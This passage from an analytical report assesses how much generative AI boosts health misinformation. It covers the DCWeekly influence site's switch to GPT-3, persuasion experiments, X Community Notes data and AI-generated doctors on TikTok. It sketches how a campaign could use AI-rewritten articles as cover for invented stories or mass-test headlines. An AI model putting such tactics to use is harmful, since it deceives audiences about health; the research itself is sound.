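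None of this amounts to uplift yet, because the internet was already full of articles linking vaccines to autism, and copying one takes seconds. Few studies examine what happens after the articles are written. *Generative AI and health misinformation* (Saeidnia, Jahani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the empirical studies published between January 2023 and August 2025 and included 15. The best evidence of what AI adds for a campaign that used to copy its articles comes from a political operation.

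### DCWeekly's switch to AI

In December 2023 the BBC, working with Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, revealed that DCWeekly.org, which looked like a Washington news site, belonged to a Russian influence operation. The site had a professional template, constantly updated stories and fake journalists. The operation used it to launder invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One was that President Zelenskyy had bought several luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

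The site's ordinary articles made it look real. Until 20 September 2023, its operators copied them word for word from a few sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit, an American hyperpartisan outlet, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. At most, they replaced the original source's name with DCWeekly's. From that day on, the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures matched stories published elsewhere on the same day. One article still carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others contained notes about the slant the operators had asked for, such as a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO.

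The switch gave researchers a rare chance to compare a real campaign before and after it adopted AI. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (*Generative propaganda*, 2025) downloaded almost every post on the site before the operation became public. They analysed the 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023, an average of about 94 a day.

Wack and colleagues found that the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch. The operators had slowed down in the two months beforehand, perhaps while they prepared the new system, so the researchers compared the new output with the busier period before the slowdown to avoid exaggerating the rise. A regression discontinuity analysis, which tests for a sudden jump at a cut-off date, also found a significant increase. The researchers cannot rule out that something else changed in the same week, such as the operators hiring more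 people or receiving more money.

The rise is better explained by an earlier shortage of suitable articles. Savings on wages cannot explain it, because copying and pasting was already nearly free. The operators wanted stories with a particular slant, and only a few hyperpartisan sites published them ready-made. With AI, they could take a neutral report from Fox News or a piece from Russian state media, translate it if necessary and give it the tone they wanted. They also used the model for some of the editor's work, having it score possible source articles for importance. One story about abuses at the US tax authority scored 75.

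The range of topics also grew. Wack and colleagues used software to sort the words of each article into 28 topics, then calculated entropy, which is higher when an article's content is spread over more topics. The average rose by about half, from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that single articles mixed more topics, but the site as a whole did not necessarily cover more of them. The new sources are more direct evidence that it did. A second method found more international news and much more about guns and crime in October than in June. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October would account for some of that, but the rise in guns and crime remained after the researchers adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. They say the shift in topics may have been an accident of the new process and not a strategy.

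The researchers then tested whether the AI articles were as persuasive as the copied ones. They picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and surveyed 892 American adults, keeping 880 of them. After reading an article, participants rated how far they agreed with its main claim and how credible the website seemed, both on five-point scales. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement from its level beforehand. The copied articles did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. Participants rated the website as equally credible whichever period the article came from, and they were no less willing to share the AI articles.

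The finding that GPT-3's articles were "no less persuasive" is impressive because they were compared with articles by professional writers with a practised partisan style. But the comparison used ten articles on each side. The researchers allowed for some participants being more agreeable than others, but a different ten articles could have shifted the result in either direction. The survey also required participants to read the articles, whereas visitors to a website can skip them.

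In the formula, the number of items went up 2.4 times and the persuasive effect of a view stayed about the same. The study did not measure views, so it does not show whether the campaign persuaded more people. If the same readers came and read the same number of articles as before, uplift was zero. DCWeekly was also not a health campaign. Its readers came for politics, and many would already have agreed with its articles on partisan questions.

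A health campaign could copy this method. Suppose the makers of a fake cancer cure set up a health news site. An AI rewrites dozens of accurate articles a day about sleep, diet and new drugs, and the owners occasionally add an invented story about a patient their product saved. The accurate articles would not persuade anyone of anything false, and a researcher who counted AI-written falsehoods would find hardly any. But the accurate articles would make the invented story look like journalism, as DCWeekly's ordinary articles seem to have done for the yacht story.

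### Experiments with single messages

Several experiments have directly compared AI-written and human-written text. They tested one-way messages, which people read but cannot answer, not conversations with a chatbot.

In the main early experiment that included health, Giovanni Spitale and colleagues had GPT-3 write true and false tweets about topics such as vaccine safety and climate change, and mixed them with tweets by real Twitter users. Williams and colleagues report that 697 people in five English-speaking countries then judged whether each tweet was true and whether a person or an AI had written it. The participants could not tell the AI's tweets from the human ones. They correctly identified false tweets 92% of the time when a person had written them and 89% when GPT-3 had.

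Out of 100 readers, about 8 believed a human's false tweet and about 11 believed the AI's. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and it concerns whether people recognise false tweets, not what they then think about vaccines. The 2021 experiments on anti-vaccine headlines found that people could believe a false headline and be no less willing to get vaccinated. The human tweets were also simply ones that people had posted, with no sign that the people who wrote them were especially good at persuading.

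Josh Goldstein and colleagues made a harder comparison, with real propaganda. Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024) describes their experiment with 8,221 Americans. The team took six English-language articles from covert campaigns that probably had Russian or Iranian state backing. For each one, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the article's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as models of style, and had it write three versions. Each participant first said how far they agreed with four of the main points without reading anything, then read an article on each of the other two and gave their view.

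GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as the originals. When a person edited the instructions and picked the best results, the AI articles were on average at least as persuasive as the originals, and in some cases more so. In Musser's terms, paying someone to review the drafts made the propaganda more persuasive as well as reducing mistakes.

The claims in this experiment were obscure. One was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall with Mexico. Few Americans have an opinion about that, and the article may be the only thing they have ever read on it, so it can change their views a lot. An article about the measles vaccine will have much less effect on a parent who has already heard about the vaccine from a doctor, family and television, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The comparison between AI and human text might still hold for vaccines, but the effect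 would be smaller. The results apply better to obscure health claims, because people have often heard only one side. Most people have never heard anything about fenbendazole, for example, except from someone recommending it.

*A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages* (Xia, Song and Zhu, 2025) compared messages by GPT-4 and by humans encouraging people to have the HPV vaccine, which prevents cervical cancer. The messages covered 17 themes, such as safety, side effects and convenience. Sixty students in China, with an average age of 23, rated how persuasive each message was on a seven-point scale. GPT-4's messages did significantly better on side effects, misconceptions about the vaccine, what admired groups do and what most people do. The human messages did better on convenience, and there was no significant difference on the other twelve themes.

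With 17 comparisons, about one will look significant by chance, and the human win on convenience is the weakest of the five significant results. GPT-4's four wins are harder to dismiss. But the students rated how persuasive a message seemed, and nobody asked them afterwards whether they wanted the vaccine, so the ratings don't show whether the messages persuaded them. The messages were also honest. It is reasonable to guess that a model good at reassuring people about side effects would be good at frightening them too, but the experiment didn't test that.

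*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants in total. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is not distinguishable from zero. If 40% of people who read a human's message agreed with it, just under 41% would agree after reading the AI's, with a margin of error from about 38% to about 44%.

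The results behind the average vary a lot between studies, and Hölbling and colleagues could not say with confidence why, because seven studies are too few to separate the effects of the model, the topic and the format. Only four of the 12 comparisons are about health. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model it covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### The 2026 meta-analysis of AI misinformation

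In 2026, the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a Swiss-based body of more than 500 researchers, published a larger analysis specifically of AI-made misinformation. It draws on 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, and it separates text from images and video. People in more recent studies rate AI-written falsehoods as more accurate and credible than people in earlier studies did, but they are more sceptical of AI images and deepfakes.

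In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, IPIE scientists Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026) write that people now often find false machine-written text more believable than true information. They conclude that text is the more immediate danger, even though politicians worry more about deepfakes. They report the direction of the trend for each medium but not its size. The only effect size they give is for a remedy, explanations and warnings given in advance, which lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations.

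The trend in text is plausible, since the models have become much better at writing, but it doesn't measure uplift. A study that finds an AI's false article more believable than a true one doesn't show that AI made the difference, because falsehoods written by people are sometimes more believable than the truth too. To measure uplift, a study has to compare the AI's falsehood with a human's falsehood on the same subject, as Spitale's and Goldstein's did. The IPIE analysis also measures how accurate or credible people find a message, not what they intend to do.

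The decline in trust in AI images should hinder campaigns that rely on them. The decline may not extend to the best current videos, because experiments take a year or more to reach a meta-analysis, and many people became sceptical after seeing images with obvious errors, such as hands with seven fingers. Valenzuela and Herasimenka acknowledge the delay. They add that most of the experiments took place under controlled conditions in the United States and Western Europe, and that most of the text studies used fixed passages, whereas chatbots that reply appear to be more persuasive.

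### Which human writer AI replaces

How much a campaign gains from AI that is as persuasive as a human depends on who would otherwise have done the writing. Suppose an AI-written article against a vaccine moved opinion by 9 percentage points, as AI text did in the large experiment on policy issues. A campaign that already had a writer as good as the humans in that experiment would gain only 1 point by using AI. A campaign whose founder writes rambling posts that move opinion by 4 points would gain 5, and one whose founder would never have written anything would gain all 9.

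DCWeekly gained no persuasiveness from AI because it had already been stealing the work of professionals. Most people who want to spread a health claim can do the same. For example, a campaign could have copied the *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor who died after a vaccination, and would have struggled to write a better one. So the fair comparison for an AI-written article is often the best existing article the campaign could have reposted, which is a much higher standard than the average person's writing. Experiments that take their human text from random tweets or paid volunteers do not make this comparison.

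However, campaigners can only copy messages that already exist, and there may be nothing to copy early in a new scare or for a remedy that nobody else sells. AI should therefore help most with persuasion when a campaign has a new claim and no good writer. Small traders with unusual products are in this position more often than governments are.

Two recent studies suggest that AI may now be starting to outperform competent humans too. In one, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), GPT-4.5 wrote social media posts asking for donations to charity, and participants could give away part of a ten-cent bonus. The AI's appeals, whether or not they were tailored to the reader, outperformed the human ones. The human writers in the first experiment had a background in behavioural science, and those in the second were ordinary Americans with a financial incentive to raise as much as possible. The second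 group is a reasonable stand-in for the amateur who runs a health page. The study also measured donations, not just ratings, although giving away a few cents of a bonus is a very small decision.

The other study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), compared AI models with real campaign advertisements. Earlier models had been about as persuasive as the advertisements. Four newer ones, including GPT-4.1, shifted opinions on immigration and the minimum wage by more than the advertisements did, although these models could hold a conversation and an article cannot. Claude Sonnet 4 had the strongest effect of the four and Grok 4 the weakest.

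If the same holds for health, a campaign that could already afford good copywriters will start to gain in persuasion as well as output. Neither study shows that the finding carries over to health. Charity appeals ask people to support something they already approve of, while an article telling a mother not to vaccinate her baby has to overcome her doctor's advice. The earlier results, which showed less of an advantage for AI, came from older models. The safest reading for now is that AI's lead over a skilled human in a single written message was close to zero in 2024 and has probably grown since.

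AI can also improve a campaign's messages by producing many to choose from. Allen and colleagues found that the effect of false vaccine posts varied a lot from one item to the next. A campaign that generates 200 headlines and keeps the five that do best in cheap test advertisements will get something much stronger than the average headline. Goldstein's team did this on a small scale by picking GPT-3's best articles by hand, and the selected articles were more persuasive. Few human writers would have the patience to produce 200 headlines, and at 44 cents each the headlines would cost $88 instead of $2. Here a lower cost does lead to a stronger effect, provided the campaign has a large enough audience to run the tests.

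### The audiences of campaigns that use AI

More and better messages matter only if people see them. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) examined nine influence campaigns that use AI, most of them linked to Russia or China. They conclude that AI has made the campaigns faster and larger, but that quality is still low and few real people engage with the results. They describe stiff synthetic presenters, broken grammar, and AI instructions left in published articles. One Russian operation, CopyCop, which builds fake local news sites much as DCWeekly's operators did, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, but its posts got minimal engagement.

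The researchers judged audiences mainly by engagement, meaning visible reactions such as likes, comments and reposts. View counts sometimes suggest a larger audience. Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 YouTube channels that praise China, had made more than 4,500 videos with AI voiceovers by 2023, and its channels had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. If all the views came from those videos, each video averaged about 27,000. Many of the videos had no comments, and some had comments that were probably from fake accounts, so some of the views may have been fake as well. But plenty of people watch videos without commenting, and they can still absorb the claims. Graphika found poor engagement with CopyCop's operation, but VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, reported that the operation had achieved very high visibility.

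*Cheap Tricks* also does not cover undetected campaigns. Investigators find operations through leftover instructions, near-identical headlines and clumsy fake accounts, so the ones they study are likely to be worse run than average. A well-run campaign with good AI text would look like an ordinary website. This is not evidence that many such campaigns exist, but a sample of careless campaigns cannot show how well AI works for careful ones. Nor does the report compare each campaign's audience before and after it adopted AI, which would be necessary to measure uplift.

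The nine campaigns were all political and mostly tried to shift public opinion in a foreign country, so an audience of a few thousand was useless to them. A seller of a false cancer cure can succeed with far fewer people. If 50,000 people see his AI-written article and one in 250 buys a $40 jar, he has 200 customers and $8,000. An analyst of influence campaigns would call that audience negligible, but the sales would keep him in business, and a few of the customers might put off treatment because of the false cure.

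## How far AI-made misinformation travels: evidence from X

Reach is hard for outside researchers to study because platforms rarely give them view counts along with a reliable list of false posts. X (formerly Twitter) comes closest to providing both because it counts each post's views and its users mark misleading posts through a public system called Community Notes.

### Community Notes

Community Notes began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Any user who signs up as a contributor can write a note explaining why a post is misleading, and other contributors rate the note. X shows it under the post only if enough raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful, so a note that only one political camp finds helpful stays hidden. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) cites research that found only about 11.5% of proposed notes meet this requirement. X publishes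 the notes and the code that selects them, so outsiders can check both.

The notes help researchers find AI-made posts because they give reasons for flagging a post. Suppose someone posts a picture of a hospital ward full of people supposedly injured by a vaccine. Detection software can analyze only the picture, and it misses more AI images each year as the generators improve. A note might explain that the real ward looks different, or that the picture came from an image generator. Researchers can sort tens of thousands of posts by reading the notes, although users leave many falsehoods unflagged, as eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports.

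X's Community Notes system has changed since researchers collected the data described below. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that six AI note writers run by X now dominate it, and Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* lists an article saying that eight bots write half of all notes. The same studies repeated today would partly measure what bots recognise as AI. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X is also testing a way to detect and tag AI-made posts automatically. If the detector is good enough, it could give researchers a count that does not depend on notes.

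### AI-made posts among 82,076 misleading ones

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) is the largest comparison of AI-made and other misinformation on X. It covers 82,076 misleading posts in more than 50 languages, all with Community Notes that raters found helpful between January 2023 and January 2025. Google's language model Gemma 3 classified 6,024 of these posts (7.3%) as having notes that referred to AI-generated content. As a check, three trained people looked at 100 pairs of posts and picked the one in each pair more likely to be AI-made. Their choices matched the model's classification 92% of the time on average.

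This method mostly misses AI-written text. Only 12.6% of the AI-made posts had no image or video, compared with 30.2% of the others. Readers in Spitale's experiment could not tell GPT-3's tweets from human ones. A note writer would probably not recognise an AI-written tweet about vaccines either, so the study would count it as human. The 7.33% is therefore the share of posts with recognised AI content, most of it visual.

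The average AI-made post had 2.8 million impressions (appearances on someone's screen), 40% more than the average of 2.0 million for other misleading posts. AI-made posts also got 48% more likes and 17% more reposts. They made up 7.3% of the posts and about 10% of the impressions.

Some of the gap comes from what the posts were about. Entertainment accounted for 18.7% of the AI-made posts but 9.9% of the others, and entertaining posts do well whoever makes them. To account for such differences, Drolsbach and colleagues used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how a post's views change with one feature while the other features stay the same. The regression included each post's topic, tone, believability, harmfulness, media type and month, along with the account's age, verification status, number of followers and number of accounts followed. In effect, it compared an AI-made video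 about crime with an ordinary misleading video about crime, posted in the same month by a similar account. Each feature multiplies the expected views instead of adding a fixed number, which makes sense when some posts get a hundred times as many views as others.

After these adjustments, the AI-made posts had 12.28% more impressions, 15.91% more reposts and 19.25% more likes. The increase in impressions fell to about 10% when the researchers kept only posts that Gemma had labelled with high confidence, and rose to about 20% when they adjusted for whether note writers had ticked a box for manipulated media.

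The adjusted figure may still be too low for some campaigns. The regression compares videos only with other videos, so it leaves out any advantage of having a video at all. AI may give that advantage to the mushroom powder seller, who could previously afford only written posts. In the researchers' check models, misleading posts with a video had about 27% more impressions than similar posts with no media. If the video caused that difference, a seller who switched from text to AI video would get about 42% more impressions (1.27 × 1.12).

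However, none of these figures measures uplift, because the study compares posts by different people. Someone who makes AI videos may be unusually good at getting attention, and so might have had more views than average even without AI.

The AI-made posts came from smaller and newer accounts, which averaged 596,041 followers and 6.9 years of age, against 881,884 followers and 8.3 years for the others. This fits the idea that AI helps people who lack an audience, but these accounts were small only relative to the others. A few enormous accounts pull up both follower averages, and the typical campaigner in this report's earlier examples would rarely appear in the data, because if a remedy seller with 300 followers posts a fake cure, probably nobody will see it and write a note.

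### The AI-made share of health misinformation

Misleading posts about health were much less likely to be AI-made than those on other subjects. Health was the topic of 3.80% of the AI-made posts and 11.22% of the others, or about 229 and 8,533 posts respectively. AI-made posts were therefore 2.6% of the misleading health posts, roughly a third of their share across all topics.

If an AI-made health post got 12.28% more impressions than another misleading health post, the 229 AI-made posts would have been seen as often as 257 ordinary ones and received 2.9% of all the impressions. The table gives views as multiples of the views an ordinary misleading health post gets.

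| | AI-made | Other | AI-made share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health posts | 229 | 8,533 | 2.6% |
| Views, if AI-made posts get 12% more | 257 | 8,533 | 2.9% |
| Views, if AI-made posts get 40% more | 321 | 8,533 | 3.6% |
| Views, if AI-made posts get four times as many | 916 | 8,533 | 9.7% |

The 2.9% is a rough ceiling on the reach that AI added within this sample. AI added less if its posts displaced human-made ones.

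The main weakness of the estimate is that the 12.28% covers all topics together, and Drolsbach and colleagues did not calculate a separate figure for health. That figure could well be different, because people may share a fake picture of a politician in handcuffs for its humor, which a fake picture of a herbal tea lacks. The average for 229 posts could also easily be a quarter higher or lower by chance, because views are so uneven that one or two very popular posts would change it. Still, AI-made health posts would have needed about four times as many views per post as other misleading health posts to reach a tenth of the total views.

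Missed AI content is a bigger worry. If note writers overlooked half of the AI-made health posts, the real share would have been about 5%. The data also end in January 2025, before good AI video was widely available. *Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that people now generate at least 6.2 billion AI videos a year, about 3.8 billion of them with Grok Imagine, the video tool of X's built-in chatbot. This estimate counts videos whether or not they were posted, so it is weak evidence about views, but a share measured in 2024 could easily be out of date.

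### Images and videos up to January 2026

Chrysidis and colleagues extend the record by a year with CONVEX, a dataset of 152,266 pairs of notes and posts. They started with 1.8 million notes that marked a post as misleading, written between January 2021 and January 2026, and kept those that mentioned an image or a video. They then used keywords and Gemma 3 to sort the posts into three types: miscaptioned media (real images or videos with a false story attached), edited media (real ones that somebody has altered), and AI-generated media. When the researchers checked 600 cases by hand, the AI labels were right for 91% of images and 87% of videos.

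In CONVEX, AI-generated media made up 16.3% of the image posts and 12.8% of the video posts. Both shares are higher than Drolsbach's 7.33%, but the difference doesn't measure growth, because CONVEX leaves out posts without images or video and includes posts whose notes were never approved, some of which may not have been misleading.

The monthly counts within CONVEX are better evidence of growth. The number of notes about edited media stayed fairly stable, while notes about AI-generated media rose steadily, and faster for video towards the end. Jumps often followed the release of new tools. Notes about AI images increased after OpenAI added image generation to the free version of ChatGPT in spring 2025, and notes about AI videos increased after OpenAI released Sora 2 and Google released Veo 3.1. This suggests that people post more synthetic media when it gets cheaper and easier to make. Note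 writers may also have looked harder for AI after each release, which would account for some of the increase.

Miscaptioned media were still by far the largest type. An anti-vaccine page that wants a frightening picture can put a new caption on an old photograph of a crowded hospital corridor, which is free and leaves no signs of AI to detect. As with articles, AI adds most when a campaign has nothing suitable to reuse, for example when it wants a doctor to endorse a product that no real doctor would endorse.

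To find out which type spreads best, Chrysidis and colleagues added up each post's reposts, likes and replies. They called a post viral if its total was in the top 1% for that month, with images and videos ranked separately. They then calculated

virality share = type's share of viral posts ÷ type's share of all posts

A value of 1 means that a type goes viral in proportion to how common it is. If AI images were 16% of image posts and 25% of the viral ones, their virality share would be 25 ÷ 16, or about 1.56. The average they found was also about 1.56.

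| Type of media | Share of image posts | Virality share, images | Share of video posts | Virality share, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 0.91 | 75.6% | 0.97 |
| Edited | 23.3% | 1.02 | 9.3% | 1.13 |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 1.56 | 12.8% | 1.25 |

An AI image was therefore about 70% more likely to go viral than a miscaptioned one, and an AI video about 30% more likely than a miscaptioned video. In absolute terms, the difference is small. Of the roughly 2,000 image posts in the dataset each month, only about 20 count as viral. If AI images went viral in proportion to their share of all image posts, they would make up three of those 20, but they made up about five. Miscaptioned images still made up more than half.

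Chrysidis and colleagues also put reposts, replies and likes on a common scale, and found that AI-made posts drew more likes relative to reposts and replies than miscaptioned posts did. Drolsbach likewise found the largest advantage for AI-made posts in likes. A repost shows a false claim to the reposter's own followers, so it is usually more useful to a campaign than a like.

AI-made videos also went uncorrected for longer, with a median wait of 11.3 hours for a first note, compared with 9.1 hours for miscaptioned videos. Raters agreed more readily on the notes for AI videos, finding 81% of them helpful, compared with 71% for miscaptioned videos. The extra two hours might explain some of the additional likes, but may have made little difference. Chrysidis and colleagues cite an analysis that found no significant drop in engagement after X introduced notes across the platform, probably because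 notes arrive too late.

### What the extra attention is worth

Drolsbach and colleagues' data cast doubt on their suggestion that the virality of AI-made misinformation points to hidden persuasive properties. Gemma rated 77% of the AI-made posts as having low believability, against 61.5% of the others. More believable posts got fewer impressions and likes, even after the adjustments, so people on X seem drawn to spectacular, implausible claims.

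Novelty, entertainment and the visual format explain the results at least as well as persuasion does. AI-made posts were more often cheerful and less often angry or gloomy than other misinformation. Someone who likes an AI video of a president running from a giant syringe probably finds it funny and doesn't believe it. People also like posts because they already agree with them or find them well made. The regression adjusts for topic and for whether a post had a picture, but not for how funny or strange the picture was.

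Low believability can cancel out extra reach. If AI-made posts get 12% more views but each view has an 11% weaker effect, the advantage disappears. As a rough test, suppose that only posts with at least medium believability can persuade anyone. That leaves 23 of every 100 AI-made posts and 38 or 39 of every 100 misleading posts made without AI. Even with the full unadjusted advantage of 40% more views, those 23 posts would get only as many views as 32 posts made without AI. By this measure, the average AI-made post on X would have persuaded fewer people than the average misleading post made without AI.

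That calculation depends on ratings from a language model that had been told all the posts were misleading. Human checkers also agreed with the model least often on believability, in 83% of pairs. The result may not hold for health posts, either. People who use AI-generated doctors to sell remedies want the videos to look ordinary, and ordinary-looking videos are less likely to attract a note that calls them AI. The 229 health posts in the sample could therefore include the clumsiest ones and leave out the most convincing.

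AI's 19% advantage in likes on X also looks small beside what poor health advice gains without AI. *Gut Health Claims and Monetization Features on TikTok* analyzed 164 videos and found that those with poor-quality claims got about 3.4 times as many likes as those with high-quality claims. Only 21 videos were in the high-quality group, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1.4 to 7.5. Even 1.4 is higher than the 1.19 for AI on X, though the two studies cover different platforms and compare different things.

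### Health misinformation on other platforms

X is used mostly for text and politics, and the results differ on platforms built around video. The best comparison is *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) by Science Feedback, a non-profit that checks scientific claims. In October 2025, its researchers and partner fact-checkers collected posts about health, climate, migration, the war in Ukraine and national politics from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They sampled 500 posts per platform and country. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be selected as one with 10,000, so the reported shares approximate what people saw, not just what people posted. Fact-checkers judged whether each post was misleading and, if so, whether it contained AI-generated images or video.

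On X, 4.4% of the misinformation contained AI-generated content. That is lower than Drolsbach's figure despite the later date, perhaps because the European sample left out entertainment. The share was 2.6% on Instagram, 7% on Facebook, 19% on YouTube and 24% on TikTok, and the fact-checkers found none on LinkedIn.

Health made up 57% of TikTok's AI-made misinformation and about half of all its misinformation. AI-made health content was therefore about 14% of all misinformation on TikTok (24% × 57%), and roughly 27% of the health misinformation that people saw there contained AI images or video. That is about nine times the estimate for X. Some of those videos may have been made by a person who only added an AI picture, so the 27% may include misinformation that would have existed without AI.

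AI video is also spreading through ordinary health content, though apparently to a lesser extent. In *AI-Generated “Slop” in Online Biomedical Science Educational Videos*, researchers judged 5.8% of 814 YouTube videos and 3.7% of 268 TikTok videos to be low-quality and AI-generated. They looked only for obvious cases and expect the true shares to be higher.

Instagram had a lot of health misinformation, but little of it was made with AI. About 80% of the misinformation there was about health, the highest share of any platform. Even if every AI-made item had been about health, AI would account for only about 3% of that health misinformation. But the Instagram sample covered only accounts with at least 25,000 followers or a verified badge, because Meta gives researchers no access to the rest. The sample would miss a new account full of AI-generated doctors until it met one of those criteria.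 The TikTok and YouTube samples had no such threshold.

On TikTok, misinformation rose from about 20% of relevant posts in spring 2025 to 25% in October. AI-made items accounted for about 6 of those 25 percentage points, so the rise is about what we would expect if AI videos had simply been added to the existing misinformation. However, the first round did not count AI videos separately, and some of the original 20% were surely AI-made.

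## AI-generated doctors on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube

AI images or video appear in roughly a quarter of the health misinformation that people see on TikTok, compared with about 3% on X. Part of the difference probably comes from videos of AI-generated people presented as doctors. Before AI, few remedy sellers could put a doctor on camera, but now they can generate a video of a fake one for a few dollars.

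An AI-generated doctor lends the seller a doctor's authority, because viewers who trust doctors trust the speaker. AI-generated text mostly increases the number of items a campaign puts out, while a convincing doctor could make each view more persuasive. That effect could be large for a seller who previously had no trustworthy spokesman.

### Whose authority the video uses

*Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education* describes the main techniques. Software can swap one person's face for another's, animate a still photograph, or create a person who never existed. *Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (Athni, 2026, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) sorts the medical fakes. For measuring uplift, the most useful way to sort them is by whose authority the video uses.

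An invented doctor has no reputation, so its authority comes from its title and costume. "Dr. Valentine", an avatar in surgical scrubs, has more than 1.3 million followers and promotes hydrogen peroxide as a remedy. Indicator reports that one viewer texted a sceptical relative, "this is a doctor and you're not".

A copied doctor is a real doctor whose face and voice a campaign has cloned. In December 2024, a fabricated television interview showed Jonathan Shaw, deputy director of the Baker Heart and Diabetes Institute in Melbourne, saying that metformin, a standard diabetes drug, was not enough and calling doctors who still prescribed it idiots. SmarterArticles' *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026), a blog post that collects such cases, also describes fakes of the British television doctors Hilary Jones, Rangan Chatterjee and Michael Mosley, which *The BMJ* investigated in July 2024.

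Some campaigns start from real footage and alter it. *Revealed*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found TikTok videos in which Professor Taylor-Robinson appeared to give advice about the menopause, which is not his subject. Some used footage of his appearance before a parliamentary select committee.

In a few cases, a real doctor is behind the videos. A network called Vitality Sphere used AI to help animate its videos, including one in which a cartoon broccoli boxes against cancer. The videos carried the name of a "Dr. Kim Bado" and got tens of millions of views. Indicator and the German broadcaster NDR found that a real doctor had run the accounts under a pseudonym and used them to sell books.

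Without AI, a seller who invents a doctor could have hired an actor or bought a stock photograph of a man with a stethoscope, and a seller who copies Hilary Jones could have printed a made-up quotation next to his picture. AI probably adds more when it copies a real doctor, since a viewer who has watched Jones for years already trusts him, and a patient who sees her own specialist recommend a cream may not think to question it.

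People often cannot tell AI-generated voices from real ones. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites an experiment in which listeners thought a cloned voice and the real voice were the same about four times out of five. They recognised an AI-generated voice as artificial only about three times out of five. The paper also cites a study in which people trusted AI doctors more when they looked older. A campaign can choose its doctor's age from a menu and change it later if sales are poor.

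Neither experiment measured the effect of borrowed authority, because neither compared a doctor's message with the same message from an ordinary person. Allen and colleagues' work on Facebook gives some reason to expect a small effect, because a vaccine headline changed people's intentions by about as much whether it came from a mainstream or a low-quality website. But a website's name under a headline is easier to overlook than a doctor who talks to the camera for a minute. Borrowed authority should matter most for an obscure supplement, when the doctor in the video may be the only reason to believe the claim.

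### Health searches on TikTok

Hallam, a British digital marketing agency, studied what people find when they search TikTok for advice, and the Guardian covered the study in July 2026. Hallam opened a new account to reduce the effect of viewing history on the results, and searched for 25 terms on health, money, education, careers and public information. Its staff then checked the 1,198 top videos for signs of AI, such as synthetic voices, visual glitches, repetitive scripts and AI-generated music.

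They found signs of AI in 235 of the videos, or about 20%. The share was highest for health, at 40%, but it varied widely between the five health searches.

| Search term | Share of top videos with signs of AI |
|---|---|
| "Health tips" | 84% |
| "Fitness" | 44% |
| "Doctor advice" | 28% |
| "Nutrition tips" | 24% |
| "Mental health tips" | 18% |

The 40% therefore depends heavily on the choice of search terms, and without "health tips" the average of the other four would be 28.5%. The category also covers AI-assisted videos, so a genuine physiotherapist who uses a synthetic voice-over could count. Hallam looked for signs of AI and did not check the videos for errors, so the 40% does not measure misinformation. "Doctor advice" is the search most likely to bring up AI-generated doctors, and 14 of its top 50 videos showed signs of AI. Some of those 14 may not have shown a doctor, and some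 may have given sound advice.

According to The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*, TikTok objected that Hallam was a marketing agency "with commercial interests" and that its results did not represent the platform accurately. Hallam does have a commercial interest, since a finding that most health tips are AI slop brings it publicity. But anyone can repeat the searches, and TikTok could publish its own figure. The more serious weakness is that Hallam gives no error rate for its staff's judgements. TikTok's second objection is partly right, because results for 25 searches cannot represent everything people watch, most of which TikTok's recommendation system chooses.

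The top AI-generated videos averaged 2.5 million views each, The Next Web reports, but the typical one gets far fewer. Hallam's engagement figures give a better comparison, though they cover all 25 searches and not just health. The AI videos had 36% fewer likes and 37% fewer comments than the others, but 9% more shares. That is close to the reverse of the pattern on X, where AI-made posts did best in likes, and it would suit a campaign better. But the 9% amounts to about 149,000 extra shares over 235 videos, and one very popular video could account for all of them.

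The 42 videos with signs of AI in the top 50 for "health tips" took places that other videos would have had. Viewers are worse off if those places would have gone to nurses and dietitians, but may have lost very little if they would have gone to human influencers selling detox teas. Either is plausible for this search.

### Followers, views and people reached

The largest counts of AI-generated doctors come from Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation that published investigations of Instagram, YouTube and Facebook between July and September 2026. Its headline numbers are in the billions, but they measure different things. Followers are accounts that have signed up for a page's posts, and views are the number of times a video has played. Reach is the number of different people who saw the video at least once, which is usually the most important number for public health and the hardest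 to get.

| Platform | Accounts | Followers or subscribers | Views | Views per follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 1,046 | 23.7 million | 1,840 million | 78 |
| Instagram | 25 | 3.6 million | 397 million | 110 |
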